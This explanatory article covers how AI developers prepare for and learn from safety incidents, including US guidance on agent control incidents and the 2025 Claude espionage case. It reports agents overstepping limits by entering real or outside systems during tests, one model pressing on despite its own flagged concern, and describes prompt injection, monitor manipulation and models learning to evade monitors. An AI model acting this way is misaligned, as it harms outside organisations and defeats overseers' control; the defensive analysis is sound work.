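# How AI Developers Prepare for Safety Incidents and Learn from Near Misses

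## What incident response plans and near misses are

An incident response plan is a written procedure that specifies who detects, escalates, contains, investigates and reports an incident. Escalating means passing a warning to someone with the authority to act on it, and containing means stopping the incident from spreading, for example by halting a run or revoking a credential. Companies first wrote such plans for breaches of their computer systems. Developers of large AI models now keep them too, because a model can turn out to be harmful after many people have started using it, and because the systems that train and test a model can fail before any customer has seen the model.

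For an AI developer, an incident is an event in which an AI system, its use or its operation causes harm or breaks a safety or security boundary. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but could foreseeably have become one. Developers can use both to find weaknesses in their defences, and a near miss does much less harm than an incident.

### The response cycle

Most plans follow a cycle of preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. During preparation, a developer works out which threats it faces, sets the thresholds that will trigger action, assigns roles and trains people in them. Detection relies on automated monitoring, user complaints, press reports and tips from outside researchers, all of which someone has to sort. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), which adapts security practice to AI models, separates real incidents from false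 alarms and from "benign positives" such as an approved security test. In the response stage, the developer contains the incident and finds its cause. Recovery returns the service to a safe state and includes a post-incident review, in which the developer investigates what happened and why, then assigns corrections. The developer reports to regulators, customers, the public and affected parties, meaning outside people or organisations whose systems, data or interests the incident touched.

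In practice the steps overlap. Reporting comes last in the list, but O'Brien and colleagues want developers to alert government agencies and industry partners as soon as they identify a potentially catastrophic risk. In 2012, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described the cycle as a loop of four phases, with lessons collected at the end. NIST's current guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced that model. According to the guide, incidents in 2012 were relatively rare and teams usually finished responding within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so a team that waits until the end to share a lesson may share it too late. In the new model, risk management runs continuously in the background and teams feed back lessons from every stage at any time.

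The people who respond to an incident have different jobs. An on-call responder sees the alert first, checks whether it is real and starts limiting the damage. An incident lead coordinates the work and calls in others. Someone senior has the authority to take expensive steps, such as stopping a training run or withdrawing a model from customers. Lawyers determine what the organisation must disclose and to whom, and communications staff deal with customers and the press, who sometimes hear about an incident from someone else first.

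The authority to shut down a system is the hardest to assign. Nelson and colleagues expect an incident response policy to name the roles that may disconnect or shut down systems. O'Brien and colleagues want a shutdown to happen whenever it is needed and only then, but these two aims conflict. Toyota let any worker on its production line pull a cord that paused production. A developer that copies this will miss fewer real emergencies but have more needless stops. Some decisions may have to be automatic because a person would act too late to prevent harm that can't be undone, such as the theft of a model's parameters or the release of a pathogen design to a user. The paper leaves each company to decide how to divide authority, but asks for a chain of command for when the top decision-makers can't be reached.

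### Two security events at METR

In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates the capabilities and risks of advanced AI models, published an account of two attacks on its own systems (METR, 2026). These small cases show how the cycle runs when an organisation is not expecting trouble.

In March an attacker stole a METR API key, a credential that lets software call a model and charges the usage to the key's owner. A METR researcher had put AI agents on a personal cloud server behind a login. The app, which the researcher had "vibe-coded" (built largely by prompting an AI), had a flaw that silently disabled the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. The attacker found the server, took the key and ran public models on METR's account for three weeks. The credits would have cost about $600,000, but the model's developer had given them to METR for free.

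METR's account gives several reasons for the three-week delay. Its staff run evaluations that use models heavily, and they had grown used to strange error messages about usage limits. Not all of them could see the requests that had hit those limits on the internal dashboard. The credits were free, so there was no spending limit and no bill that might have alerted staff. Once staff realised that the extra usage did not come from any evaluation, they revoked the researcher's access, stopped and copied the server, replaced every credential on it and warned the AI company concerned. An outside security firm checked their findings. METR then introduced a security review for any app that a researcher wants to put online, and added spending alerts to keys where it could.

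In early May someone tipped METR off that hackers were targeting it. They appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They scanned METR's public systems, with heavy use of AI agents, and tried to phish its staff. METR turned off nearly all its public-facing services while it worked out the scope of the attack. During the same period, a public tool for viewing evaluation transcripts had a bug that could have let an outsider reach unpublished data, including some sensitive model output mistakenly stored in the database. The attackers had probed this tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug. METR took the tool down in the first days of the response, then restored it with the bug still in it. The attackers did not try it again. An independent researcher later found and reported the bug, and METR paid a bounty.

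METR calls these events both "incidents" and "near-misses" in the same post. The May attack fits "near-miss" well enough. March is harder to classify, since an attacker got in, stayed for weeks and used up something of value, which breaks a security boundary on any ordinary reading. But the researcher had no access to confidential models or data, so the attacker did not reach METR's sensitive material. March was an incident because of the loss that occurred, but it was also a near miss because a more privileged account could have led to a much larger loss.

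The research has the same ambiguity. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) sorts near misses by whether a person or a system averted the harm, and whether they did so by acting or by refraining from acting. One of its examples is the 2016 Bangladesh Bank heist, in which some of the money had already gone when a Deutsche Bank employee queried a misspelt word in a payment instruction and so prevented additional losses of around $850–870 million.

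Official definitions also differ on where a near miss ends and an incident begins. The European Union's NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law, counts an event as a near miss if it had the potential to compromise data or services but came to nothing, whether or not anyone stopped it. The US definition of an incident that Nelson and colleagues use includes anything that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" information or an information system. An attack stopped just before it succeeds could therefore be a near miss under the EU definition and an incident under the US one. The new AI laws add their own thresholds. An organisation will learn more from recording what happened and what stopped it than from debating which label applies.

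### Kinds of failure

A developer's plan has to cover events with different causes. Misuse is the deliberate use of a working model to cause harm. A model-release failure is a harmful fault in a model's behaviour that the developer's pre-release checks did not detect. An operational failure is a fault in the systems or procedures that the developer uses to train, test or serve a model.

Control incidents do not fit neatly under any of these headings. In a control incident, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits, although nobody told it to. US guidance from October 2026 uses the term "SI control incident". On 30 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable information about what people have actually observed from AI systems (Painter,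 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a 2026 case in which Anthropic gave its model Claude a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest to find a hidden marker. The prompt stated that there was no internet access and set no boundaries on where the model could go. Claude encountered real systems and treated them as part of the exercise. This was not misuse, because no person intended harm. The faulty test set-up points to an operational failure, but a faulty set-up leads to a break-in only if the agent keeps going. The agent's conduct looks more like a fault in the model, except that it came to light in a test and not in a product that had passed its checks. The institute sees the same dynamic in a case at OpenAI, where a model kept pursuing its goal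 after its own reasoning had flagged a problem. If a plan assigns misuse, model behaviour and infrastructure to different teams, it may be unclear which team is responsible for an event like this.

### Correcting a model that people already use

When the trouble lies in a model that is already on the market, the developer has a good many options short of switching it off. O'Brien and colleagues named these options "deployment corrections" in September 2023, building on an earlier list of safety controls by Toby Shevlane and others. They run from mild to drastic:

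| Correction | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block individuals or groups, or keep access only for an approved list |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts, of calls the model makes to other software, of end users, or of applications built on the model |
| Restrict capabilities or features | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can take into account at once, stop customers from training the model further, limit its autonomy |
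| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, offer only narrower versions, cut off tools such as web browsing |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model from the market, power off the machines it runs on, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review approves |

A developer can combine these measures. In one hypothetical case in the paper, a company raises its cap on prompts per hour, and people start running autonomous agents on its model, including some that try to destabilise the government of a small country. The company restores the old cap for everyone except safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, whom it had listed beforehand. It lifts the cap several months later, after identifying the culprits. In another hypothetical case, attackers use a rival's leaked model to write prompts that defeat a company's filters faster than its staff can patch them, and the company's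 model starts to give out dangerous biological information. The staff consider keeping access open for approved customers but conclude that the attackers could hack those accounts, so they withdraw the model altogether.

Withdrawing a model gets harder the longer it has been in use. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay within 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model that made things up, within three days. Neither had yet been built into many other products. Suddenly shutting down a model that supports an essential service can itself do serious harm, and customers may leave for a less cautious competitor. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to include the possibility of corrections in their contracts and to agree on fallbacks in advance with safety-critical customers. These might be ordinary software, human operators or a rollback, which replaces a faulty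 model or configuration with an earlier version. A rollback helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault, and a developer that cannot be sure of this may have to withdraw that version too.

All of this assumes that customers reach the model through an interface the developer controls. Some developers instead publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy can run it on their own hardware. The developer then cannot block accounts, cap traffic, see prompts, or stop users from removing filters. It can take down the download page and publish a warning, but existing copies go on working, so most of its chance to prevent harm comes before the release. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models from their framework because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable". Stolen weights pose the same problem.

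The 2023 list is also of little use when an agent breaches its limits during training or testing. There may be no customer access to restrict, and containment means stopping the run, cutting the agent's network access and revoking its credentials.

### Why near misses look like proof of safety

METR reacted to its two events by hiring a security lead and extending its monitoring. Research on risk suggests that people often do the opposite. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines near misses as events in which chance helped avert failure, and argues that organisations find it harder to learn from them than from obvious failures. Managers tend to judge a near miss by its outcome, which was good. In one experiment, a simulation where the hazard was wheel damage, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same failure data but withheld a paragraph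 about earlier near misses from the second group. This design separates statistical risk, which was the same for both groups, from the risk that people feel.

With Matthew Cronin, they then studied more everyday choices in a two-part experiment, which Newswise summarised. The participants were members of the public and experts in risk analysis and natural disasters. In the first part, participants decided how much flood insurance to buy. Those who had experienced a near miss with flood damage chose less insurance than the others, and some chose none. In the second part, participants decided whether to evacuate before a hurricane, and those who had earlier escaped harm by chance were less willing to leave. The experts followed the same pattern as the public. The summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is better evidence that the bias exists than of how much it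 matters.

A few harmless outcomes are weak evidence that a fault is safe. A fault that leads to harm one time in ten will still pass harmlessly three times in a row in about 73 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). For a fault that leads to harm one time in a hundred, the figure is about 97 per cent. Three harmless passes therefore barely distinguish the two, although they may feel like a track record to the people involved. METR's transcript tool went back online with its bug and nothing happened, and a team that knew only that could easily have concluded that the tool was safe.

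Some studies have not found complacency after near misses. Dillon's *Close encounters* recounts a study by Dow and Cutter of evacuation in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina and Hurricane Fran followed. They expected that people might discount the second warning but found no evidence that people did. In *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas*, an experiment on security decisions, people with a near-miss experience chose the safer option significantly more often when the question presented the outcomes as gains.

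Whether a near miss makes people complacent or prompts them to act may depend partly on how they describe it afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) address this question in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. People who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the next danger and take more risk, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). Dillon distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which leave people believing they can withstand the hazard, from "vulnerable" ones, which leave them aware of how close they came to disaster. The same event can be seen either way, and a post-incident review that records only that the defences held will encourage people to see it as resilient.

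Outsiders can treat a near miss as good news. Van Steen and colleagues cite a study by Schuetz and others (2025) in which investors valued companies more highly after a near miss with ransomware than when no attack had taken place. Ransomware is malicious software that locks data until the victim pays. The investors' response is partly reasonable, because a defence that has stopped a real attack has passed a test. But an attack can also fail because the attacker was unlucky, and the share price does not distinguish between the two cases.

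A near miss may never reach anyone in the organisation who could interpret it. Tinsley attributes the failure to learn partly to dysfunctional leadership and partly to more basic psychology. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (BYU News, 2014) describes Peter Madsen's research on two decades of in-flight anomalies in uncrewed NASA missions, which supports the point about leadership. Staff were less likely to report near misses when the agency's safety climate was poor, and reporting improved when the agency put safety ahead of its other goals and stressed the project's significance.

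## Tabletop exercises and the 2026 US guidance on preparation

Near misses happen by chance, and staff do not always report them. A developer can learn some of the same lessons by running a tabletop exercise, a discussion in which the people who would respond to an incident work through a fictional one. A facilitator describes a situation, the participants say what they would do, and the facilitator then adds facts that disrupt their plans. For example, In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting.

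In an hour-long tabletop discussion, a developer can discover that two managers each believe the other has the authority to stop a training run. Nobody issues the stop command during the discussion, so the developer has to run a drill to find out whether it works. In a drill, people actually carry out part of the response.

### The CISA exercises of 2024

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran two tabletop exercises on AI in 2024 through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies and other governments. The first, in June, brought together more than 50 AI experts from government and industry for four hours at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia, according to SecurityWeek.

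CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* sets out the objectives of exercises in which participants worked on an incident that unfolded in several stages. The organisers wanted to learn what information companies and agencies could usefully share during such an incident, how well companies' own procedures would work, and where both sides' plans needed improvement. They also wanted to collect information that an exercise on a conventional cyberattack would miss.

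In the second exercise, in September, CISA tested its draft playbook for cooperation between government, industry and foreign partners during AI security incidents. The participants were AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that were building AI into their operations. Including both makes sense because a developer might notice odd requests to its model while a power company notices odd behaviour in its own software, and neither would recognise an incident until they shared what they had seen. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025.

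For the June exercise, CISA counted an event as an incident only if it threatened the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of another system that the AI enables or has created, or of the information stored on any of these. The event also had to be serious enough to disrupt the system's behaviour and require someone to intervene. An attack that corrupts the data behind a bank's fraud-detection model would easily meet this definition.

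The working definition that NIST shares with the CISA playbook is a poor fit for an agent that breaks into a stranger's server. The server is neither enabled nor created by the AI system, and the agent may be working as well as it did before. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) distinguishes several roles an AI system can have in an incident, such as the attacker's target or a tool for deceiving people. The working definition covers the AI system as victim or target. That was a reasonable starting point in 2024, but by the summer of 2026 developers were reporting incidents in which the AI system was the source of the trouble.

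CISA offers the scenario materials for others to reuse and explains that lessons from the exercises would go into the playbook. Its page on the series gives no findings, such as how long participants took to contact one another, what they got wrong, or which parts of the draft changed after September. The series is therefore good evidence that companies and government have practised together, but not of how well they did.

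### What developers have promised

Some developers have publicly committed to rehearsing their responses to incidents. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, which sets out the safeguards the company will adopt as its models become more capable, included a commitment to write procedures for incident scenarios and run exercises on them. Examples included pausing training when a model reaches a capability threshold, responding to a security incident involving model weights, and dealing with severe jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) in a deployed model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for safety drills and recommended at least one a year. OpenAI wanted its staff to develop default responses to foreseeable emergencies and test how those responses would hold up under the pressures of its business and culture.

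Both companies have since rewritten these documents. The older versions show what the companies once promised, but those promises do not bind the companies under the new versions.

Outsiders also cannot tell from a promise alone whether a developer has run a drill. A record of the drill would list the date, the scenario, the roles that took part, the times they achieved and the corrections that followed. A developer has a fair reason not to publish all of this, since a list of what went wrong would help an attacker. But it could publish the date and the number of corrections still open without much risk, and show the rest to an outside auditor.

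### The May 2026 workshop

The US government's interest in the subject goes back to the AI Action Plan of July 2025. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes a passage from the plan that calls on the government to build AI into existing incident response doctrine for the public and private sectors. NIST held a workshop on AI incident response on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities, standards bodies and civil society, and later summarised the discussion in NIST Internal Report 8621.

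Participants described several ways in which ordinary incident response breaks down with AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists the main ones:

- Tools that watch networks, computers and logins may not notice that a model's behaviour has changed or that an agent has taken an action without permission.
- An agent may hold access to many tools and online services, so disconnecting one machine may not contain it.
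- A model can produce different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident after it has happened.
- Model providers, cloud companies and resellers may each hold part of the evidence, and a customer without the right contract may not be able to get it.

Participants also warned that agent failures could unfold faster than people can react, MeriTalk reported. If so, organisations have to prepare much of their response before an incident begins. Saul (2026), who runs the team that helps Amazon's cloud customers with security incidents, gave the workshop a list of preparations. An organisation should catalogue the credentials that its software uses, map where its data flows, and document how its AI system fails, including how a compromise could look like normal behaviour. It should also draw up a containment decision tree, which sets out what staff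 can isolate without breaking the live service and what could happen if they do nothing.

NIST plans to revise its incident response guide, SP 800-61, in response. According to MeriTalk, the agency is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. It also plans to form a community of interest, which could use tabletop exercises to find gaps in the guidance. The report gives no deadlines for this work. One item on the list, voluntary principles for agents that leave their task scope during training and evaluation, has already appeared.

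### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which sets out ten voluntary practices. "Super intelligence", or SI, here means what most people call AI, not only systems more capable than people. ExecutiveGov reports that a recent executive order directs US agencies to use the new term in official communications. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

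The practices concern control incidents. According to the National Law Review, the agencies' definition covers significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the controls an operator uses to limit a task or preserve human oversight, whether those limits are explicit or implicit. The corresponding term, "SI control near-miss", covers both imminent and foreseeable risks.

A control incident requires an uninstructed action, meaning one that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take. Suppose an attacker hides commands in a web page, a technique known as prompt injection, and an agent that reads the page emails confidential files to a stranger. The agencies treat this as an instructed action, so it is an ordinary cybersecurity incident but not a control incident. If the agent emails the files because it has worked out that doing so will help it finish its task, it is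 a control incident. The distinction is useful for working out causes afterwards, but it is of little use to the person who receives the alert, who will see the same outgoing email in both cases and has to stop it either way.

#### Prepare

The agencies begin with technical limits. A developer should give an agent access only to what its task requires, run it on machines that are discarded after one use, and block all network traffic except to approved addresses, which the agent reaches through a monitored gateway. It should pay special attention to any way an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unobserved. The agencies tell developers to design these controls assuming that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The 2026 case in which Claude encountered real systems during a hacking exercise shows why. If developers wrongly believe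 that a test has no internet connection, their mistake becomes dangerous once the agent finds the connection.

Organisational preparation includes severity scoring, drills, channels for outsiders to report problems, and independent external auditors. Severity scoring means grading each event by fixed rules and attaching a response to each grade, so that the person on call does not have to decide alone whether to wake an executive. Escalation was a weak point in OpenAI's July 2026 incident, as a later section describes. If the score measures only the harm that has already occurred, every near miss will get the lowest grade. This is the same error that Dillon and Tinsley found in managers who judged a near miss by its good outcome. A better scale would also count what the agent could have reached and how many defences were left.

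The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that a developer should carry out a structured risk assessment before a training run, evaluation or deployment, and should start or resume the work only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. Staff then know who accepted the risk and whom to call when it changes. A single assessment may cover several runs, which keeps the work manageable for a company that starts many of them in a week. However, a team may add a new tool or network connection halfway through a series and carry on under an approval that assumed neither. A developer that relies on shared assessments should therefore list the changes that invalidate an assessment.

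The agencies also want developers to attack their own controls before relying on them, using both people and AI systems. An AI system used this way may get past the controls it is testing, and the agencies caution that developers should use AI systems for this only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems.

#### Detect

For each agent, the developer should define the intended security boundary and the permitted actions, then monitor the model, the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools), the machine and the network. Monitoring several layers matters because an agent's own account of its actions may be wrong or incomplete, while a network log records a connection even if the agent doesn't report it. Agents should not be able to read or change the logs.

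Developers should also plant canaries, which are decoys such as a false password that no legitimate task would use. Canaries are easy to set up, and their alarms are fairly reliable because anyone who uses the password has gone somewhere they should not be. However, an agent that never comes across a canary will not set it off.

Developers also need to test their monitors. Many use one AI model to read another's output, and text from the monitored agent could manipulate the monitor. The agencies therefore advise developers to treat the agent's output as if it might contain an exploit aimed at the monitor.

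#### Respond

The National Law Review lists the evidence to keep for an investigation: model weights, intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the test environment, network logs, and actions that the agent attempted but the controls rejected. Rejected actions are easy to discard because they had no effect, but they are likely to be a developer's best record of near misses. Logs should be timestamped, tamper-resistant, and detailed enough for investigators to reconstruct the agent's steps and its recorded reasoning.

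A model may not repeat its behaviour, so a log that nobody saved may be impossible to recreate. This complicates the advice on preparation. If the developer discards machines after each use, an agent cannot hide something on them for later, but the evidence is also lost unless the developer copies the logs elsewhere during the run. Privacy is another constraint, as workshop participants pointed out that the prompts, outputs and records of tool use that help investigators may also contain sensitive information. The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the new practices with their deletion schedules before an incident.

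People should check the key facts of an investigation, with cross-checks by models from outside the investigated model's family. A model from the same family might share its weaknesses and repeat its mistakes.

Developers should shut down the affected agents automatically and pause similar ones until investigators know whether they were involved. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies want a shutdown policy to cover not just bad behaviour but also cases where a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. A monitor that raises no alerts may have stopped working, so a developer that keeps the run going is assuming that nothing is wrong. After the shutdown, staff revoke the credentials that the agent reached, rebuild the environment and look for anything the agent left behind that could restore its access.

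#### Recover

Before restarting agents, the developer should rebuild from versions it has verified, fix or report the weaknesses the agent exploited, and confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. Someone should then document the decision to restart and the remaining risk.

The hardest part of this stage is verifying that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. One method is to replay the agent's trajectory, the recorded sequence of its steps. The developer can run the new monitor on those steps and note when it raises an alarm, or submit the old network requests to the new gateway and check which ones it blocks. This test can quickly show that a plausible fix does not work. A monitor also fails the test if it raises an alarm only after the agent has done the damage.

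A successful replay shows that the controls would stop this agent from taking this route. It gives little evidence that they would stop a different route to the same outcome, which a capable agent may well look for when blocked. Developers can vary the recorded steps to cover some of the alternatives. They should also replay ordinary runs, because a monitor that flags everything will pass the first test, but staff will soon learn to ignore it.

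Incidents during training need extra care because training changes the model. If a developer penalises the model whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving, the model may learn to stop or to misbehave in ways the monitor does not detect. The agencies call for "training-safe recovery", meaning procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect.

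#### Report

The last three practices concern affected parties, government and the public. A developer should notify organisations whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those the agent only passed through to reach other systems, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders.

The next step is to file any reports that the law requires, which a later section covers, and then voluntary reports on control incidents and near misses to the centres at NIST and the NSA that deal with SI. The voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. An ordinary security report would describe the compromised system and might omit the agent's reasons. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, distinguishes formal notification to a designated authority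 from the continuing exchange of knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. The practices call for both. The agencies also recommend sharing details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

The practices are voluntary, but the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. It also expects the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. A company that has never held a drill might then have to explain why to a court or an insurer.

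### Organisations that agents harm

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga objects that the guidance serves the wrong people. The executive counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of these incidents reached an outside party. None of the outsiders was training or evaluating an agent at the time, yet the guidance mainly addresses organisations that do. The executive has a commercial interest in the question because Mitiga's business is protecting such outsiders, but the objection still deserves an answer.

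Practice 8.1 tells the developer to notify affected parties, and the timelines and transcripts that the guidance advises sharing would give them information they could not get from their own logs. However, the guidance does not advise these parties on their own response. Practice 6.4 illustrates the difficulty, because it tells the developer to revoke credentials "under the organization's control", which is all a developer can do. If an agent has used a password on another company's server, only that company can cancel the password, and it can't do so until it hears about it.

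The value of notification depends heavily on how soon it arrives, so a developer could follow the practice fully and still send a nearly useless notice. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach of three companies. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days. With those logs, an affected party notified after 84 days would have six days left to save the earliest evidence, and one notified after four months would already have lost it.

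The objection is weaker on identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and permissions through which an agent acts in other people's systems. The author is right that the monitoring practice leaves this out, but other parts of the guidance cover least-privilege access and the revocation of credentials, and ExecutiveGov reports that the guidance refers readers to a separate CISA and NIST report on protecting identity tokens. The definition of a control incident is a more serious problem for companies that deploy agents, because it excludes actions that follow from prompt injection. A company whose agent has been hijacked by an attacker will have to look elsewhere for guidance, even though the affected organisation has the same damage to repair whether or not someone instructed the agent.

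### A worked exercise

The following exercise and all its times are fictional. A developer is testing an agent on long programming tasks over a weekend. The facilitator mixes discussion with live steps, because saying "I'd call the vice-president" takes three seconds but the call itself may take an hour. Participants make real phone calls and stop a dummy run, and a colleague in another office plays the outsider. An observer records the time of every step and does not help.

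At 02:10 on Saturday, a monitor alerts the on-call engineer that the gateway blocked the agent's attempt to reach an address outside its approved list. She opens the alert at 02:18. The severity scale measures only harm done, so she correctly follows the plan by giving the event the lowest grade and leaving a note for Monday.

At 02:30 the facilitator tells her that a similar request got through an hour earlier. The agent has now crossed a boundary, so the plan requires her to reach someone who can stop the run. The run's owner is asleep with his phone on silent. The plan names one vice-president but no deputy, and the vice-president is on a flight. After several calls to colleagues, she gets the research director's private number and reaches the director at 03:25.

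At 03:30 the facilitator adds that the test machines will delete themselves and their logs as soon as the run stops. The director wants to stop the run and the lawyer wants to keep the evidence, and they argue for twenty minutes. Then somebody suggests cutting off the network first, copying the logs, and stopping the run last. This is a good answer, but the on-call engineer doesn't have permission to do any of it. She finds a colleague on the infrastructure team who does, and he stops the run at 04:05.

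At 04:10 the facilitator reveals that, according to the copied logs, the agent found a password and used it to sign in to a server at a small software firm. The firm has already written to the developer's support address to ask about the connection, but nobody reads that address at weekends. The lawyer wants to know the full extent of the access before telling the firm anything, and the communications manager has no template for the notice. At 06:25 the colleague playing the firm receives a message that identifies the password, includes the time of the sign-in and a contact, and states that the investigation is not finished.

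At Monday's review, the team agrees on a correction for each delay, with an owner and a due date. Six weeks later, it holds a second exercise on another weekend, with a different engineer and different facts, because repeating the same scenario would mostly test people's memories.

| Step | First exercise | Cause of the delay | Correction and owner | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a decision-maker after learning that a request got through | 55 minutes | One named executive and no deputy | A weekend rota of three people with authority to act, whom the alert system calls in turn (research director) | 11 minutes |
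| Stop the run after reaching the decision-maker | 40 minutes | Dispute over evidence; engineer lacked permission | On-call engineers may cut the network and stop any test run without asking; logs copy continuously to separate storage (head of infrastructure) | Run stopped 4 minutes after the engineer learned of the breach, before the decision-maker answered |
| Notify the outside firm after finding the sign-in | 135 minutes | No template; wait for complete facts; unread inbox | A pre-approved first notice, a lawyer on call, and weekend cover for the support address (general counsel) | 70 minutes, against a target of 60 |

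Letting engineers stop test runs on their own authority will cause some needless stops, as it did on Toyota's production line. The developer accepts this because a needless stop wastes a few hours of computing, but it still requires the director's approval to stop large training runs.

The team also changes the severity scale to account for what an agent could have reached, and replays the first exercise's log to check the change. The 02:10 alert now gets a high grade, as intended. The earlier request, which got through, still raises no alert because the monitor reports only requests that the gateway blocks. Nobody had noticed this during the exercise or the review. The infrastructure team extends the monitor to cover completed requests and replays the log again, and the first alert comes an hour sooner.

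Staff missed the notification target again in the retest, after losing half an hour looking for a security contact at the outside firm. TechRadar advises organisations to make themselves easy for AI developers to find, but developers can't count on other firms having done so. The general counsel's correction stays open, and she adds a list of national cybersecurity agencies that can pass on a warning when a firm has no published contact. She also sets a date for a third test.

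## Misuse: the Claude espionage campaign and the Tumbler Ridge account

Misuse begins with a person who intends harm, unlike the exercise above, in which nobody had told the agent to sign in to another company's server. The model may do exactly what its developer built it to do, in which case a rollback achieves little. The developer has to find the person's accounts, close them and decide whom to warn.

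Anthropic faced these decisions in September 2025, when hackers used its models to break into other organisations. OpenAI faced them three months earlier, when its staff reviewed the ChatGPT account of someone who later killed eight people in Canada.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The main source on the espionage campaign is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, about two months after the company detected the attack. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, a tool for running Claude as a programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations. Its first targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a "handful" of the intrusions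 succeeded.

The group's operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split the campaign into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from exploring a network to attacking it. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It based this estimate on the pace and volume of requests in its own records, so outsiders can't check it. Claude also claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and the operators had to verify its results.

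A filter that judges one request at a time had little evidence of this attack. Anthropic says it detected the campaign because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second, faster than any person could by hand. To catch a similar campaign earlier, a developer would have to look at all of an account's activity together, and at groups of accounts that behave alike.

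Over the ten days after the detection, Anthropic's staff worked out the extent of the campaign, using Claude to analyse the data. They closed accounts as they found them. Closing an account early stops its harm but also alerts the operators, who may switch to accounts investigators have not found. Anthropic does not say how many accounts it closed.

The company told the authorities and industry partners about the campaign, and notified affected organisations "as appropriate". This wording does not make clear whether it contacted all of the roughly 30 targets or only those the group had breached. A target that kept the group out would still have reason to want a warning, because the group could try again with another tool.

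Anthropic then improved its classifiers, the models that sort requests by risk, to recognise more kinds of cyberattack. It also began prototyping a system for detecting autonomous attacks early and developing new methods for investigating large operations run across many accounts. It has published no figures on how well these measures work, although replaying the recorded sessions would produce some.

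### What other defenders could learn from the report

Critics objected that the public report lacked evidence that other defenders could use. Security teams usually want indicators of compromise, traces such as server addresses or file fingerprints that they can search for in their own logs. Anthropic published none and named no victims, so a company that feared it was a target could not use the report to find out. Anthropic also did not publish its grounds for attributing the campaign to the Chinese state, so outside analysts could not check the attribution.

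The report gives part of the answer. Anthropic privately shared information with the authorities, industry partners and some of the affected organisations, and may have included the indicators. The group also relied mostly on common open-source security tools, which would leave the same traces when used by many legitimate testers.

Developers have a further reason for secrecy in misuse cases, because the adversary can read whatever a developer publishes. If Anthropic explained which pattern had triggered its alarm, the group could avoid that pattern next time. This is a good reason to withhold detection methods but a weaker one to withhold old server addresses, since the group already knows which servers it used and that Anthropic has closed its accounts. Publishing those addresses after the investigation would have done Anthropic little harm and given other defenders something to search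 for.

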